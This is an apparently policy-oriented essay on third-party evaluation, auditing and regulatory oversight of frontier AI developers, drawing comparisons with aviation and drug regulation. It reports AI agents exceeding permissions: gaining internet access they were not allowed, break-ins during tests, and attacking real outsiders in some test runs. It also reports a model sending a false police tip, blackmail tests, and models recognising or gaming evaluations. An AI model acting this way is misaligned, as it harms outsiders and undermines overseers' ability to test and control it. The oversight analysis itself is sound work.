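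Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Outside evaluators already get some access, but few rules cover the other four.

Aviation has rules for reporting defects, ordering repairs and checking that airlines comply. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes that regulators do not accept a manufacturer's assurance that an aircraft is safe, and that oversight continues for as long as the aircraft flies. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about certain serious defects within 24 hours of identifying them. If the FAA decides that a defect makes a type of aircraft unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive, which describes the danger, the required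 inspection or repair, and the deadline. The FAA can also require the manufacturer to submit a corrected design for approval. An airline that flies an aircraft without complying with a directive breaks the law, and FAA inspectors can check its maintenance records.

Outside findings can lead to action very quickly. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of the same design, and on 24 January it approved the inspection that each had to pass before flying again. Boeing and the airlines did the work, but the FAA decided when it was good enough.

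The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is a closer match for AI evaluators because it cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends a safety recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable or the reasons for refusing. The board then publishes whether it considers the response acceptable.

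A similar rule for AI companies would be fairly easy to write. A developer that received a serious finding from a recognised evaluator would have 90 days to say what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. It could put details that might help attackers in a confidential version. The developer could still refuse to act, but researchers would no longer have to guess whether 154 missing responses meant that developers had fixed the problem without saying so, had a reason not to act, or had ignored the finding.

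Checking a fix to an AI model would be harder than checking an aircraft repair, where an inspector can see whether a mechanic has replaced a bolt. A model that stops misbehaving on the original test may only have learned to recognise that test, so an evaluator would need new tests and access to the corrected version. Models also change every few months, so a directive that took a year to write might apply to a model no longer in use.

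Aviation also shows that formal oversight can fail, because a duty to respond to findings is of little use if the people responsible for making those findings depend on the company. Before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts AI with medicine, where companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies run and pay for many of their own trials, but they must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a drug and must keep watching for side effects afterwards. Those requirements, rather than who does the testing, are the main difference from AI. They put the burden of proof on the company, as *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* recommends.

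*Learning from Other Models*, by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, reports a suggestion that financial reporting could provide a framework for AI accountability. It also mentions companies' environmental and social reports, which follow many different standards and may not produce results that anyone can compare or act on. AI evaluations have the same weakness. A company that receives five findings, each with its own method and scale, can more easily dismiss the worst one.

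### Auditing the company as well as the model

In January 2026, ten months before the Belfer Center study, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits modeled more directly on those in finance. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would need secure access to non-public information, such as training processes, decision records and staff interviews.

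Most outside testing so far has examined models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Such testing may reveal a jailbreak, but it will not reveal that the company leaves its internal tests unmonitored. In late May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff had already seen agents get internet access they weren't allowed. An auditor who could interview staff and read internal incident records would have had a much better chance of noticing this than someone testing the finished product.

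Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less reason to rely on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
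- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust and look more widely at the company's systems and procedures. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

The levels matter because "independently audited" could otherwise describe very different checks. An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that a company's filter blocked a set of test prompts. An AAL-2 auditor should be better able to find out whether customers get the same filter and whether staff had reported it failing. AAL-4 is meant to rule out that the company is hiding a more dangerous model, which neither of these lower levels could do.

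Audits at AAL-2 would close several gaps in the Belfer Center study. An auditor could see fixes that a company hadn't announced and confirm that a promised safeguard exists. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. For GPT-5.5, that could have meant another test once OpenAI had settled on the final safeguards.

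The proposal does less to make companies act. The board and executives would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and outsiders would see a summary or a redacted version. A company could learn that its safeguards were inadequate and continue as before. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will put pressure on companies by asking for audits. That might work on a company that needs government contracts, but a developer with close competitors could decide that a bad audit would hurt it less than a delay.

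An auditor that depends on a client's fees also has a reason to be lenient. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, restrict staff moves between auditors and developers, and stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain business from more audits, though they also know better than most how little evaluators can currently see.

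### From proposal to law

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, founded an organisation called AVERI to promote such audits. AVERI has since run a pilot involving Google DeepMind in which the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to train its next model to pass the test.

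Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits by law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which AVERI supported, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them.

A compliance audit checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, even if that framework is vague. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, GAAIA, a draft federal bill, would also have auditors judge whether the company's measures against catastrophic risk are adequate. CAISI would license the auditors, and its budget would rise tenfold to $100 million a year.

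A later version of the bill adds more features of aviation oversight. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of AI, so a bad finding could have consequences before a release. Only the very largest developers would need a licensed auditor, while other large developers would have an annual compliance audit. The bill would also block state laws on third-party auditing, presumably including the Illinois requirement, before the first audit under that requirement had taken place.

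*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company that passed a narrow audit could cite it in court or in advertising, even if the audit never covered the danger that later hurt someone. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring every published audit summary to state the level of assurance, what the auditor did not examine, and which earlier findings the company has not fixed.

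## How reactions change who may test and what is published

A test finding does a developer little harm if nobody acts on it. By autumn 2026, however, findings had kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and ended the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a break-in during a test had led California to sue OpenAI. Such consequences give developers and governments reasons to control who tests a model and what the testers publish.

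### Reasons to publish

Admitting a failure can make an organisation's other results more believable. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, and a week later AISI's *Incident Report* gave a full technical account. The institute asks companies to be open about such failures, so it would have lost much of its authority if it had hidden its own.

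Developers also publish to win customers and influence rules. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra at launch as its most aligned model to date, and Anthropic's Jack Clark cited the blackmail tests before a House committee to argue for safety work. Even an alarming result can attract customers, which is why sceptics called the announcement of Mythos Preview marketing.

The largest developers now have less choice about what they publish, because California requires them to release a summary of their risk assessments by the day a model is released. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). However, reports made to officials may never become public.

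### Safety reports that came late or never

A company in a hurry can launch a model before finishing its safety report. OpenAI did this in February 2025 with Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) criticised OpenAI for rating the underlying model "medium" risk while only promising a system card. The card appeared about three weeks after the launch and gave the same rating. Google also took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released that March as an "experimental" model. xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4 that summer.

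Some developers published little or no safety information about their models. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. For Llama 3.1, they found only a statement from Meta that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 were open-weight models, so neither company could have recalled its model after release.

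A safety report published after a launch can't help anyone decide whether to launch, and a company can avoid reporting altogether by calling a release "experimental" or "not frontier". Late or missing reports don't prove that the companies were hiding bad results. The late system card for Deep Research, for example, contained no great surprise.

A report that comes out on time can still be selective. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed five outside testers, including METR, Apollo and the British and American institutes. It said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

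### Reasons to withhold

Companies also worry about liability. OpenAI's openness about the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face break-in may now help California's lawsuit. Anthropic faced a smaller embarrassment after Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, which the company disclosed only on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic may just have been slow to notice, but a company that never searched its records could have avoided this criticism.

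Fear of helping rivals affects what outside evaluators can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning traces, and explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could go into the public version. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than before each launch. A bad result is therefore less likely to delay a particular product, which probably makes companies more willing to take part.

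A share offering gives a company reasons both to withhold and to publish unfavourable findings. Investors pay more for a company that seems to have its products under control, but they can sue if a prospectus leaves out something important. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September, while it was preparing its November flotation. This evidently did not stop it from publishing very unflattering findings, although outsiders can't know whether it held others back.

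### Britain's access to American models

Governments can also decide who tests. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could have the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week.

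On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Kelly understood it to cover Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

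The security argument is reasonable, because a model that can break into American systems is dangerous in anyone's hands until the flaws are fixed. The claim about long-standing policy is harder to believe. UK AISI had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June, and had tested Astra only three weeks before the Politico report. Those tests would fit the policy only if American testers had finished first both times.

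It is also unclear how much the companies withheld. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and Politico thought the company had complied with the request. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is not known whether it withheld Sol and Luna. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

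The White House reversed its position on 11 October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Butcher's (2026) summary of British press reports, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Butcher wrote that Washington had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but The Straits Times described a request. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, which had lost Fable 5 to a government order in June.

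*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the reversal. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least five weeks. American developers can share unreleased models with the institute again, but they don't have to, because the institute has no legal power to demand them. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. Narayan's plans for October included stricter reporting of AI-related breaches by companies that run critical infrastructure, which would not help the institute see a model before release. The US government could also reverse its position again. Two days after the reversal, Conner pointed out that the government's unpublished framework might restrict sharing with foreign governments.

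Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. It could develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard, set requirements for British testing firms, and study ways to verify what AI agents do. Nobody in Washington could easily stop this work, but it would not replace tests before release, when a finding can still change the model that customers get.

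### Evaluators inside the companies

While Britain was losing and regaining access, the two companies were preparing to give a few chosen outsiders much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally).

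At OpenAI, each organisation agrees the scope of its work with the company, so OpenAI can exclude a question by not agreeing to it. An agreed scope had already limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Employee-like access at Anthropic should make it easier for METR to follow unexpected leads, though Anthropic still decides how far that access goes.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four evaluators publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay a report. An evaluator could refuse to wait, but it might then worry about getting its next contract.

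METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, part of which it plans to spend on investigating incidents. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire may have closer financial ties to AI companies. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all outside assessors compensation that did not depend on their findings, and that some declined it. If the same policy applies to the embedded teams, these three can each choose whether to take OpenAI's money. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has also invested in Goodfire.

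Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes METR look more independent than it is. Bank examiners get their authority from the law, so a bank can't end their visit or decide what they may see. American national banks pay fees to their regulator, the OCC, but they can't dismiss it. Evaluators' independence therefore depends less on who pays them than on whether the company can send them away, as Anthropic and OpenAI can. METR's one advantage over bank examiners is that it can publish findings, which they generally have to keep confidential.

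Embedded staff should still learn much more than earlier reviewers. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company gave it some internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR could assess what Anthropic chose to share but had little chance of finding a document that nobody had mentioned.

### What a tester needs to support a claim

The main study of testers' access, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026), came out before these arrangements existed. It reviewed published evaluations and earlier research and found that outside evaluators had inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks to do their work.

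Evaluators need time to repeat tests and fix the ones that don't work. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't design new tests for the specific model.

A short test can easily miss rare behaviour. In UK AISI's July incident, agents attacked outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. If every run carried the same risk, a tester with time for only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no attack, and a tester with time for thirty would have had an 8% chance.

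Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model, each of which they pair with a matching amount of information:

- **Black-box** testers can send prompts and read answers, and sometimes the model's reasoning. This may be enough for a minor update.
- **Grey-box** testers can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and can train it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
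- **White-box** testers can inspect and change the model's internal states. This suits a very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the result.

Deeper levels of access let a tester measure things that a black-box tester has to guess. For example, a tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate how likely a dangerous answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Further training can bring out an ability that the model's safety training had hidden.

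Information about the company's own tests is just as important, because outsiders need it to check the company's claims. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement had some value, but METR could not have checked it without seeing those results. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so even a good published result is less reassuring than it used to be.

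Developers have real security reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on discussions with 39 experts and listed seven risks of such access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that stays open after the test. The study had Google's support, but it also criticized developers for restricting access out of fear while evaluators lack the information they need. Attackers have already targeted at least one evaluator, METR, which reported that they stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

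Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. A tester can examine a model's internal workings through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers, or can work at the developer's offices. Longer tests may also force a company to delay a launch, or the company may change the model while testers are still working on an older version. These problems are better reasons to start outside tests earlier than to keep them short.

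### Who has to prove what

Some critics think the basic problem with outside testing is that it leaves the burden of proof on the people who suspect danger, and that better access would not fix this. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is. In the critics' view, a company that wants to go ahead despite this disagreement should have to prove that its work is safe. Evaluators can't supply that proof, as UK AISI itself acknowledges.

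The critics add that testing makes sense only if a law bans companies from releasing models that fail, and that evaluation has taken talent and money away from the campaign for such a law. They also doubt that evaluators who depend on companies for access can speak freely, and point out that people move between the companies and the organisations that test their models.

Evaluators reply that they never claimed to act as regulators. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight. Other defenders of this work argue that a law requiring safety tests needs people who know how to run them, so building up evaluators now makes strict rules easier to pass later. In most countries a product is legal until lawmakers restrict it, and lawmakers usually want evidence first. The United States, for example,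 did not require drug companies to show that new medicines were safe until 1938, after a poisonous one killed more than a hundred people.

That example also supports the critics, because waiting for evidence led to those deaths. If the worst dangers of AI are as bad as some experts fear, nobody could pass a law afterwards.

The charge that evaluators keep quiet to protect their access is less convincing for UK AISI. On 28 September, during the dispute over access, it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Twelve days after access was restored, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model often went ahead with attacks in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that they would harm real people. A government institute can probably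 annoy a developer more safely than a small organisation that depends on being invited back, so these two reports are weak evidence of how freely private evaluators can speak.

Whether testing puts the burden of proof on the people who suspect danger depends on what happens when the result is unclear. When tests of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra left the developers uncertain, they treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution. But each company was following its own rule about its own tests. An outside evaluator who reports that a danger can't be ruled out has no way to make the company wait.
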